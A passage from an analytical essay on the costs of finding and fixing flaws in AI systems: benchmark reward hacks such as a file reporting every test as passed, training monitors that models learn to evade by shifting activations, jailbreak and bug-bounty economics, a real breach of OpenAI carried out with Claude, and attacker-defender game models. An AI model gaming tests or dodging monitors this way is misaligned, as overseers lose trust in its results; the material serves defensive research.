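When Wang and colleagues had an agent patch each benchmark, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, only four of the patches had cut the hack rate by more than half. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the code an agent submits runs in the same container as the tests. BenchJack added a nine-line file that reported every test as passed. A patch to the scoring code can forbid that file, but the model still controls the container where the tests run.

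The four benchmarks that held up better had safer designs, such as ones that kept the model's workspace separate from the scoring. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the hack rate on these four below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

Zeng and colleagues begin with that separation, copying only the model's finished work to a clean machine and scoring it there. An attacking agent then reads the scoring code and looks for a way to cheat, a second agent patches the hole, and the attacker tries again, for up to 15 rounds. After each patch, the scoring code must still accept known correct solutions, and a fresh model must still be able to solve the task without cheating.

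GPT-5.6 Luna did this work on 102 tasks, and the researchers then attacked the results with the stronger Claude Opus 5. The attack success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when Opus 5 couldn't see the scoring code, and from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could. The honest success rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. The test without the scoring code is closer to training, where a model usually can't see that code, although over a long run it can learn a good deal about the code from the scores alone.

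Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than a single repair. On one task, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The repairing agent wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the repairing agent built the comparison directly into the test. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and made one repair, Opus 5 still succeeded 83.3% of the time when it could see the scoring code, compared with 63.1% after the repeated rounds. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds, which cut the success rate by 19 points, while the next 13 cut it by only 14.

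The checks on honest solutions also matter. Without them, the honest success rate fell to 71.2%, because patches that blocked cheating also blocked correct work. Similarly, Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote to block hacks also failed the official fix. Finding a hack is now cheap, but a repair is of little use until it has been tested. In one run, a model acting as judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

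### The price of an audit and the price of a bad benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The company had built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws.

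OpenAI doesn't say what the reviews cost, but we can make a rough estimate from how many there were. If each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, building the benchmark cost about $255,000 in expert time, and the later audit cost at least $41,000. At 30 cents per task, an automated audit of all 500 tasks would cost $150.

A $150 audit wouldn't have fixed the whole benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct work, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. An agent looking for reward hacks would miss these, though a search for contradictions like the one by Tu and colleagues might find them. OpenAI also complained that models had been trained on the problems and that some could reproduce the official fix from memory, which repairing the tests wouldn't solve. The models of 2024 were also much worse at auditing than today's.

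Still, a bad benchmark does the most harm through the decisions people base on it, and an early audit would have helped with those. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* reports that removing the flawed tasks it found raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed how models ranked. Companies use such rankings to choose models, and OpenAI also tracks coding ability as part of its safety policy.

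The replacement OpenAI recommended in February, SWE-Bench Pro, fared little better. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by agents, with a researcher making the final call, marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The agents' review was fairly good, but it was weakest on tests that let incomplete work pass, the defect most relevant to reward hacking. This defect was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models hacked it by copying solutions from edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

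Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took much more work than auditing it would have. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the repair and kept 642 tasks. At $100 an hour, that is $40,400, or about $84 for each of the 480 tasks that Rajan says they repaired or retired. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and still found hacks on 23.

The same arithmetic applies to a training run. Suppose a developer plans a $1 million run on 10,000 environments. Auditing them all at 30 cents each costs $3,000, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of wasting the run by at least 0.3 percentage points. If 22% of the environments are hackable and engineers repair them at $84 each, the repairs cost another $185,000. The audit and repairs together then have to lower the chance of a wasted run by about 19 points to pay for themselves in saved computing costs alone. Dropping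 the hackable environments is cheaper, provided the developer has enough others.

It is uncertain how often hackable environments spoil a training run. Rajan cites a controlled experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests changed later performance by only 0.20 points. But Rajan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learn to cheat in realistic coding environments can start to misbehave in other ways. If cheating does spread like this, a developer who counts only wasted computing will spend too little on audits.

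### Penalising the hacks that remain

A developer who can't fix every flaw in the scoring can try to detect hacks during training and penalise them. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on coding problems where it could replace the test function with its own. One monitor was a language model that read the answers, and the other was a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations, like the one in Anthropic's filters. They ran each version of the experiment ten times.

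With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. The monitors were accurate before training, but the model learned to produce hacks they missed. A developer can mistake this for success, because the monitor flags fewer hacks while the model keeps cheating.

The monitor's accuracy mattered less than whether its mistakes followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but sometimes gave the wrong one at random. One that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real monitors. Training can exploit a consistent blind spot, just as it exploits a weak test, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With a 90% accurate monitor of this kind, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

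Penalising hacks more often or more heavily suppressed them better but also made the model more evasive. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs prevented hacking when the researchers repeated those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the model's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. A developer who later used that probe to check the finished model could be falsely reassured, so there is good reason to keep at least one monitor out of training.

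Models also hack less when honest work earns reward more often. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, hacking fell with or without a monitor. They then applied their findings to a medical chatbot that could earn reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses and a biography writer that could do so by inventing facts. Some of the redesigned monitors returned hacking to its level before training.

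The size of the penalty can determine whether training removes a hack or only stops encouraging it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a method in which a stronger checker examines some of the answers that passed a weak test. Training compares each answer with the average of its group, so an answer is reinforced only if it scores above that average.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass, all 4 are hacks, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The group average is 0.25, so training pushes each hack up by 0.75 and each failure down by 0.25. If the checker catches the hacks and marks them as failures, all 16 answers earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If each caught hack earns −1 instead, the average becomes −0.25. Training then pushes each hack down by 0.75 and each honest failure up by 0.25, exactly reversing the original lesson. In general, if a pass earns a and a failure earns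 b, the reward for a caught hack that does this is

2b − a

With this penalty, removing hacking took half as many checks when the groups with the fewest passes were checked first as when groups were chosen at random. When a caught hack earned only the ordinary failing reward, checking those groups first gave no advantage. The experiments used small models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their attempts, so larger models may need a different balance.

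A large penalty does little to prevent a hack that doesn't trigger it. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their environments by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many overall. The penalties applied to bad outcomes such as a suspended account, and a good loophole avoids those outcomes.

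## Reports, bounties and the people who must check them

Developers can fix a reward hack without consulting anyone, because they control the scoring. When an outsider finds a flaw, one person has to write a report and another has to decide whether it is correct and what to do about it. Agents have made reports much easier to produce, but recipients have no more time to check them than before.

### What an accepted repair costs

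The cost of a validated finding, as described earlier, covers generating candidates (G) and validating them (V). Pesoli and colleagues add three further costs for a flaw that someone actually repairs. The finder may have to show that the flaw does real damage (I). Someone has to prepare a repair package (R), which contains the patch, tests and an explanation. The maintainer then does the triage (T), which means ranking, reviewing and releasing the repair. If the maintainer repairs every genuine flaw,

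cost per accepted repair = (G + V + I + R + T) / (N × p)

where N is again the number of candidates and p the share that are genuine. G and V apply to every candidate, while I, R and T apply only to the genuine ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security firm searches a large open-source program and finds 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are genuine. Without agents, each possible flaw takes 20 hours of expert time at $100 an hour, or $2,000. With agents, each costs $20, a hundred times less, and nothing else changes.

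| Step | Work | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 100 candidates | $2,000 each, then $20 each | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Validating 100 candidates | 2 hours each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Showing the impact of 20 flaws | 3 hours each | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Preparing 20 repair packages | 5 hours each | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Triage of 20 repairs | 4 hours each | $8,000 | $8,000 |
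| Total | | $244,000 | $46,000 |
| Per accepted repair | | $12,200 | $2,300 |

When candidates became a hundred times cheaper to generate, the cost of each repair fell only about fivefold. Generating candidates fell from 82% of that cost to 4%, and validation became the largest item at 43%. Even if candidates were free, each repair would still cost $2,200.

The firm will probably spend some of the savings on more searching. Its old budget now pays for five such campaigns, which would produce reports that take the maintainers 400 hours to triage instead of 80. If they can spare only 80 hours, the extra campaigns will mostly add to a backlog of unchecked reports.

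The burden on maintainers grows if the firm sends them its raw candidates. The firm then pays $2,000, and the maintainers do the other 440 hours of work. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging these campaigns by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, which here falls from one fix every 4 hours to one every 22. In open-source projects, many of those hours are unpaid, so they don't appear in anyone's accounts. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the search to pay for validation and a proposed patch before reporting anything.

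More accurate agents would help with validation but not with triage. If 90 of the 100 candidates were genuine, validation would cost $222 per repair instead of $1,000, but the maintainers would have 360 hours of triage to do.

### What real campaigns have cost

In a two-week search of the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Some of the other 90 may have been ordinary bugs still worth fixing. Nobody has published how long people spent checking the reports, so Pesoli and colleagues try a range of assumptions. At half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. If the search cost between $5,000 and $20,000, that adds another $227 to $909 per vulnerability. So the two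 costs were probably of the same order of magnitude, even though the model was expensive.

A thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. People sometimes call this a "$20,000 bug", mistaking the total for the cost of one finding. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average, before anyone checked it. The run that found the most publicised bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

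The share of findings that are genuine has risen quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on what agents can do in vulnerability research, reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview. An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 94.5% on one company's code in October. The best agents now check their own work about as well as an expert, so much of the V in the formula can be automated too. But a maintainer still can't tell whether a report came from one of these systems or from someone who pasted a file into a chatbot.

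### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, also counted how many reports from different programmes led to a fix. Between 5% and 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk did, compared with 58% to 94% of those from small, curated programmes and from searches built into the code owner's own workflow.

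| Programme | How reports reach the owner | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
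| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding that curation makes reports five times more likely to succeed, because the programmes also differ in their targets, in how many of their reports are valid, and in how severe and how old the flaws are. Age matters a lot because maintainers have had years to deal with Project Zero's reports and only months to deal with many of Anthropic's. The low rate for bulk reports also predates language models, since syzbot is a conventional fuzzer that tests the Linux kernel.

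A programme with a lower fix rate can still lead to more fixes. Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits, has led to 506, compared with 469 for the three curated programmes combined. But maintainers had to deal with 2,118 reports from Patch the Planet and only 525 from the curated programmes.

Invalid reports explain only some of the failures. XBOW, a commercial agent, submitted reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. The companies judged about 640 of its 886 closed reports (72%) to be genuine, but by June 2025 they had fixed only 130 of those flaws. Some fixes will have come later.

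The share of reports that are valid varies greatly between projects. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only about 5% of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. At wolfSSL, which makes encryption software, the figure was 97%. If checking a report takes an hour, curl's maintainers spent 20 hours per real flaw and wolfSSL's spent about one. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in July 2025 of "death by a thousand slops" and announced the end of the project's bounty in January 2026. By October he was describing many good reports, though mostly about minor flaws. The worst of the machine-written nonsense may therefore have been temporary. Good reports take longer to deal with, because someone has to fix the flaws they describe.

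Owners who search their own code avoid much of this trouble. Mozilla connected Mythos Preview to its existing fuzzing and bug-tracking systems, which removed duplicates and tested patches before release. That search found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Lbath and colleagues count three vendors, including Mozilla, that shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code, though the other two may not be typical of the industry.

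### Why a jailbreak is harder to check than a crash

A maintainer who receives a file that crashes a program can confirm the crash by opening the file. Jailbreaks are harder to check because the model may refuse when the developer tries one, and a refusal proves little. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all end in refusals. The developer needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Those attempts cost about a dollar, but a person or an automated grader has to judge each answer, and FAR.AI's automated graders missed almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks.

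The developer then has to decide whether the answer matters. A crash that lets an attacker run code is clearly a problem, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a vague paragraph on explosives adds anything to what is in a library, and an expert may have to check whether it is correct. Software flaws also have widely used severity scores, which help maintainers choose what to fix first. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, so a finder and a developer have no common reference if they disagree about the size of the reward.

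A report about leaked data can be ambiguous in another way. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) gives his own account of telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other people's personal and health information to him. A language model can invent convincing patients, so the text alone can't show whether the information came from a real user's account. An outsider can't settle this, so the developer has to search its own records. After the case was reopened, OpenAI accepted it, gave it the highest priority rating and paid $2,000.

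Several developers may also need the same report. Many software products can also share one faulty library, but the library's maintainers can repair it once for everybody. A jailbreak that works on four companies' models has no common source to repair. It probably works at a different rate on each model, so each company has to run its own 59 attempts and train its own filter.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and many co-authors, proposed a system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI. People would report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would send each report to every company affected.

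Adoption has been partial. FLARE-AI, described earlier, is a design for the common form. Developers have also started to accept a wider range of reports. OpenAI originally excluded model safety problems from its bounty, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026 it launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse and harm that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The shared system for passing on reports has made the least progress.

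OpenAI's old objection described the problem fairly, because jailbreaks are hard to repair. But a developer that can't fix a flaw neatly still benefits from knowing about it, if only to add it to the tests for the next model.

### What finders earn

OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported in March 2025 that the maximum for the company's older security bounty had risen from $20,000 to $100,000.

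Typical payments are much smaller. The technology news site DIGIT found that the safety programme had paid for two reports, at an average of $500, a few days after it opened. The security bounty was averaging $590.95. At $100 an hour, $590.95 covers less than six hours' work, including time spent on ideas that lead nowhere.

Anthropic's 2025 bounty offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. How generous that is depends almost entirely on how good the safeguards are. In FAR.AI's random searches, finding one cost an average of $58 on Grok 4.5 and would have cost at least $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If Grok's developer had offered $25,000 for each universal jailbreak, FAR.AI's expert could have claimed $9.6 million for 385 of them, many of which were variations on the same ideas. A developer with weak safeguards should run its own search before offering a bounty, and should pay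 only once for each underlying weakness.

A contest avoids some of the cost of checking. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Gray Swan builds each simulated setting and decides in advance what counts as a successful attack, so nobody has to argue about it afterwards. This turns much of the cost of validation into a fixed cost, which makes sense when people will submit hundreds of thousands of attempts. It also means contestants attack only the settings Gray Swan thought of.

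Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, which may be why prizes of this size are necessary. The best contestant in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge because it means setting up websites, files and tools. Contestants can use agents of their own, but the rules require a person to supervise them.

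### The Hacktron report

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The case gives unusually clear figures for what a serious finding cost and earned. We can learn little from it about the price of attacking a model, because the researchers exploited ordinary software flaws and didn't use a jailbreak.

OpenAI's public help forum runs on a program called Discourse and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they suspected a break-in at the forum could lead further into the company. On 23 July they noticed that Discourse handled one image format differently from the rest, passing it to a library called libheif. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the software and asked it to look for security problems.

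Claude found that the installed version of libheif lacked some security fixes. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the package that Discourse used did not include the change, so a specially made image could corrupt the server's memory. Collins (2026) reports in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* that the researchers struggled to turn this flaw into a working attack with Opus 4.8 and succeeded after Anthropic released Opus 5.

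By the morning of 25 July they controlled the forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, gave them access to employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through the coding agent Codex, to the company's internal code. They proved this by having an employee's Codex propose a harmless change to that code, and then stopped. The whole effort took less than 72 hours. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later.

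The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI tokens, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September. That leaves at least $3,500 for labour, or 35 hours at $100 an hour, shared between three people who had been studying AI companies for months. The work probably lost money. But Hacktron got a great deal of publicity, and *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* (Pedhapati) carries a notice that OpenAI now works with the firm to find flaws in its systems. For a small firm, that contract may well be worth more than the bounty.

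The $6,500 payment looks low beside a maximum of $100,000, given that the researchers could have reached employees' connected GitHub, Slack and email accounts. OpenAI said its rules excluded testing on the forum, so it paid only for the flaw in its own sign-in system. The rule is understandable, because a company can't easily authorise attacks on another company's servers. But without the break-in, the sign-in flaw would have looked much less serious. A criminal would have ignored the rule, and a more cautious researcher might have stopped at the forum and never found out how bad the problem was.

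### Whether to pay for findings or for repairs

Bounties make sense when the finder knows something that nobody else is likely to discover soon. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders independently rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Agents that search the same code in similar ways should find the same flaws more often. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as if it were already public.

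*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the long dispute between researchers who want to publish flaws at once, to force a response, and vendors who want time to prepare a patch. The case for keeping a report secret until there is a fix is weaker if attackers are likely to find the same flaw within a week, because a 90-day wait then mostly keeps the information from the people who could protect themselves.

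The number of different finders credited in CVE records also rose to 10,326 in the first ten months of 2026, from 3,987 a year earlier. People or groups with no previous credit received 70% of the credits.

Still, good findings are not yet a commodity. Trend Micro describes a round of the hacking contest Pwn2Own in which five teams attacked OpenAI's Codex using a similar, already known idea, yet only one entry duplicated another. Many people could also have looked at how OpenAI's forum handled images before Hacktron did.

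For an understaffed open-source project, paying for more findings is probably a mistake. Suppose a funder spends $10,000 on 20 reports at $500 each. If maintainers fix a quarter of them, as in the better bulk programmes, the money leads to five repairs, which the maintainers make unpaid. In the invented example above, preparing and releasing a repair took nine hours. At $100 an hour, the same $10,000 would pay for 11 repairs from the existing backlog of validated flaws.

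Lbath and colleagues similarly recommend that bounty programmes and funders pay more for reviews and patches than for further findings, though they say this is a deduction that hasn't been tested against the records. Patch the Planet's results offer some support, as maintainers fixed 24% of the flaws it reported but merged 69% of the patches it submitted. The programme may have written patches mainly for the flaws that were easiest to fix, in which case the gap overstates the benefit of including a patch.

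A company like OpenAI has the staff to close a serious hole within a day, so finding the hole can still be the slowest step. For such a company, $6,500 is a bargain for a report that lets it close a route into its internal code. It has less reason to pay for unverified reports of possible flaws, which its own agents can produce.

Some large buyers are already changing what they reward. Google paid out more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, and in April 2026 it changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the reports it finds most useful. Pesoli and colleagues expect buyers to pay little for a report of a possible flaw alone, and more for one that includes a reliable demonstration and a tested patch. OpenAI's maximum reward of $7,500 already depends on whether the flaw can be reproduced and whether the report suggests a fix. OpenAI also says it is investing with partners in Daybreak,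 a programme that helps approved defenders validate flaws and test repairs.

Requiring proof with every report would be a simpler way to protect maintainers. Two bounty programmes have adopted this rule, but nobody has measured its effect. It should work well for crashes, where an agent can produce the proof and the maintainer can run it in a minute. For a jailbreak, the finder would have to submit a success rate over many attempts on a named version of the model, and the developer would still have to decide whether the answers were dangerous.

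## The race between attacker and defender

Whether a flaw is worth finding depends on whether attackers would have found it too. That depends on how hard they search, which depends on what they expect the developer to do. An attacker who expects the developer to fix a flaw first, or to lock intruders out within a day, may not bother to look.

Majumdar and Chavan, who worked out when testing and repair would be complete, also model this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on responding to attacks, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

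### When an attack stops paying

The game is about a single flaw that neither side has found yet. Five numbers describe it:

- m is the rate at which the defender finds and closes the flaw before an attack. If m is 1 per month, this takes a month on average.
- μ is the rate at which the defender closes the flaw once an attacker is using it.
- v is what the attacker gains per month of use.
- r is the attacker's search productivity. With effort a, the attacker finds the flaw at a rate of ra.
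- c is the cost of one unit of effort, which the attacker pays in advance.

The model assumes that neither side gets closer to the flaw by having searched for longer, so the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). A winner can use the flaw for 1/μ months on average, which is worth v/μ. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

profit = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, because the chance of winning can't exceed 100%. The best effort is the point where one more unit adds exactly as much expected gain as it costs:

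vrm / (μ(ra + m)²) = c

Rearranging gives

ra + m = √((vr/c) × m/μ)

If the right-hand side is no bigger than m, the attacker's best effort is zero. That happens when

mμ ≥ vr/c

Below this threshold the attacker does search, and the chance of a compromise is

1 − √(mμ / (vr/c))

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker would gain $10,000 a month from a flaw in a company's email assistant, and that $2,500 buys enough searching to find it in a month on average. Then vr/c is 10,000/2,500 = 4. The defender needs a month to find and close the flaw unprompted, and half a month to close it after an attack, so m is 1 and μ is 2. A successful attack is therefore worth $5,000. The first $25 of searching buys about a 1% chance of success, worth about $50, so starting the search is profitable. The attacker does best by spending about $1,000, which gives a 29% chance of success.

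| Change | m | μ | vr/c | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| Attacker's search becomes ten times cheaper | 1 | 2 | 40 | 78% |
| Defender's discovery also becomes ten times faster | 10 | 2 | 40 | 29% |
| Defender's repair also becomes twice as fast | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0% |

Majumdar and Chavan don't say so, but their formula implies that equal gains in discovery cancel out. If m and vr/c both rise tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the chance of compromise. The attacker's $1,000 buys ten times as much searching, but the defender also searches ten times faster. So if agents help both sides search equally well, whether the defender ends up better off depends on repair. Doubling m again in the last row would have reduced the chance of compromise as much as doubling μ. If the cost of the attacker's search then halved again, that would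 cancel either gain and bring the chance back to 29%.

The table also favors the defender, because m covers both finding a flaw and closing it. Suppose the defender spends two weeks of the month on each. Finding the flaw ten times faster then cuts the total only from 4 weeks to 2.2, which raises m to about 1.8 instead of 10. The chance of compromise falls from 78% to about 70% instead of 29%.

A defender who wants to deter attacks altogether should usually improve both rates, since only their product matters. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the product has to reach 40. If a unit of m costs as much as a unit of μ, the cheapest way to get there is to raise both to about 6.3, which takes 9.6 extra units in total. Raising only the discovery rate would take 19 extra units, and raising only the repair rate would take 38.

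Deterrence may also cost more than the attacks would. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, the best plan left a 58% chance of compromise whether or not the defender could invest in faster repair. But faster repair cut the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 time units. The experiment used illustrative parameters, not ones taken from real attacks.

### How much depends on the assumptions

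The assumption that attackers pay for the whole search in advance is probably the least realistic. Someone who rents an AI agent pays as it runs and can stop at any time. In the example, such an attacker spends an average of $2,500 on searching for each success, which is worth $5,000. Searching is then profitable however good the defender is at discovery, because the attacker stops spending if the defender repairs the flaw first. The defender can make the attack unprofitable only by repairing the flaw soon enough after a break-in to cut the value of each success to $2,500 or less. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the defender has to lock the attacker out within about 18 hours.

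That argument goes slightly too far, because an attacker can't always tell that the defender has fixed a flaw and may keep paying to look for it. Some costs, such as building a toolkit, also come up front. The truth is probably between the two versions, and repair matters more than in the original.

The game also models only one flaw. If a company had ten flaws like the one at the starting point, each with its own separate race, the chance of at least one compromise would be 97%.

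Attackers also differ in how much they have to gain. Raising mμ to 4 would deter the attacker in the example, but a government that valued the same access 100 times as highly would still search, and would get in 90% of the time. To deter every attacker, the defender has to exceed the threshold for the most motivated one.

Deterrence also requires attackers to know how good the defences are. They can partly judge a developer's repair speed from how long earlier jailbreaks kept working, but they can't see how quickly its internal red team finds flaws. A fast red team can still find flaws before attackers do, but it won't deter them from trying if they don't know how fast it is.

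Finally, the defender can't start repairing until it notices the attack. It may notice a stolen mailbox sooner than a jailbreak that one person uses in private. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, μ is zero, so by this formula testing after release doesn't deter attackers. In practice, jailbreaks of such models still lose some value as better models come out.

### When attackers bring in other attackers

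People who find a working jailbreak often post it, and others copy it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this spread as a branching process, a type of mathematics also used to describe population growth. In the model, some attackers find a flaw independently, and each attacker using it draws in others. Every attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw and put it in a queue for patching.

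If attackers bring in others faster than attackers leave, the expected number of attackers grows exponentially. The chance that the flaw is still undiscovered shrinks exponentially. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if this chance shrinks faster than the number of attackers grows. The same condition applies to patching, where the relevant rate is the defender's spare capacity, or the rate of patching minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

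If attackers multiply faster than either defensive rate, the expected number of exploits per flaw is infinite, because a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers. Most flaws still attract a modest number of attacks. The real supply of attackers is finite, so "infinite" here means very large. In a second version of the model, interest in a flaw fades with time and the average stays finite.

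In Cosandal and colleagues' main example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 0.20. A flaw is exploited 34 times on average. They then suppose that AI doubles the rates of discovery and patching, as well as the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, which is ample. But the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

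This result depends on which rates AI speeds up, so it is not a clear counterexample to the idea that equal gains cancel. Cosandal and colleagues hold the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and depart at 0.25. Growth is the recruitment rate minus this departure rate, so doubling recruitment alone more than triples growth. If attackers also finished twice as fast, growth would be only 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw. If new flaws appeared twice as fast as well, every rate would have doubled, and the result would again be 34 exploits per flaw, in half the time.

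Their conclusion that the slower defensive step sets the limit is more robust. They prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching speed, the best split makes the discovery rate equal the spare patching capacity. A developer that already finds more flaws than it can repair should therefore spend its next dollar on repair.

The model probably exaggerates the danger from public jailbreaks, because it treats the developer's discovery of a jailbreak as independent of the number of attackers. Developers can read the same forums as attackers, so a jailbreak that spreads quickly is also easier for them to notice. But a single attacker can use many agents without publicizing the jailbreak. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

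### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Neither theoretical model lets attackers choose their target, but someone who wants help writing malware doesn't care which AI provides it. FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 on one leading AI model, while the estimate for another was at least $14,200. A sensible attacker would use the first if it was good enough for the job. Making the second twice as hard to break would then do little to reduce malware, because few attackers would be paying to break it. For this kind of misuse, the relevant cost in the investment game is that of getting help from the least secure AI model that is good enough.

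Often the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published hacking tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after a few repeated requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

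Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight V4-Pro both always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

Safeguards on the best closed models therefore mainly prevent misuse that weaker models can't yet support. This is still valuable because Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits, so an attacker who needs the hardest exploits has a reason to pay for a jailbreak of a closed model.

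With prompt injection, the victim chooses the model, so an attacker who wants a particular company's email has to beat the assistant that company uses. Because many attackers will settle for any company, a better defence may partly push attacks onto other companies. But it still protects the company that paid for it, which gives companies a much stronger reason to invest against prompt injection than developers have to invest against jailbreaks.

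### Whether it helps to find flaws first

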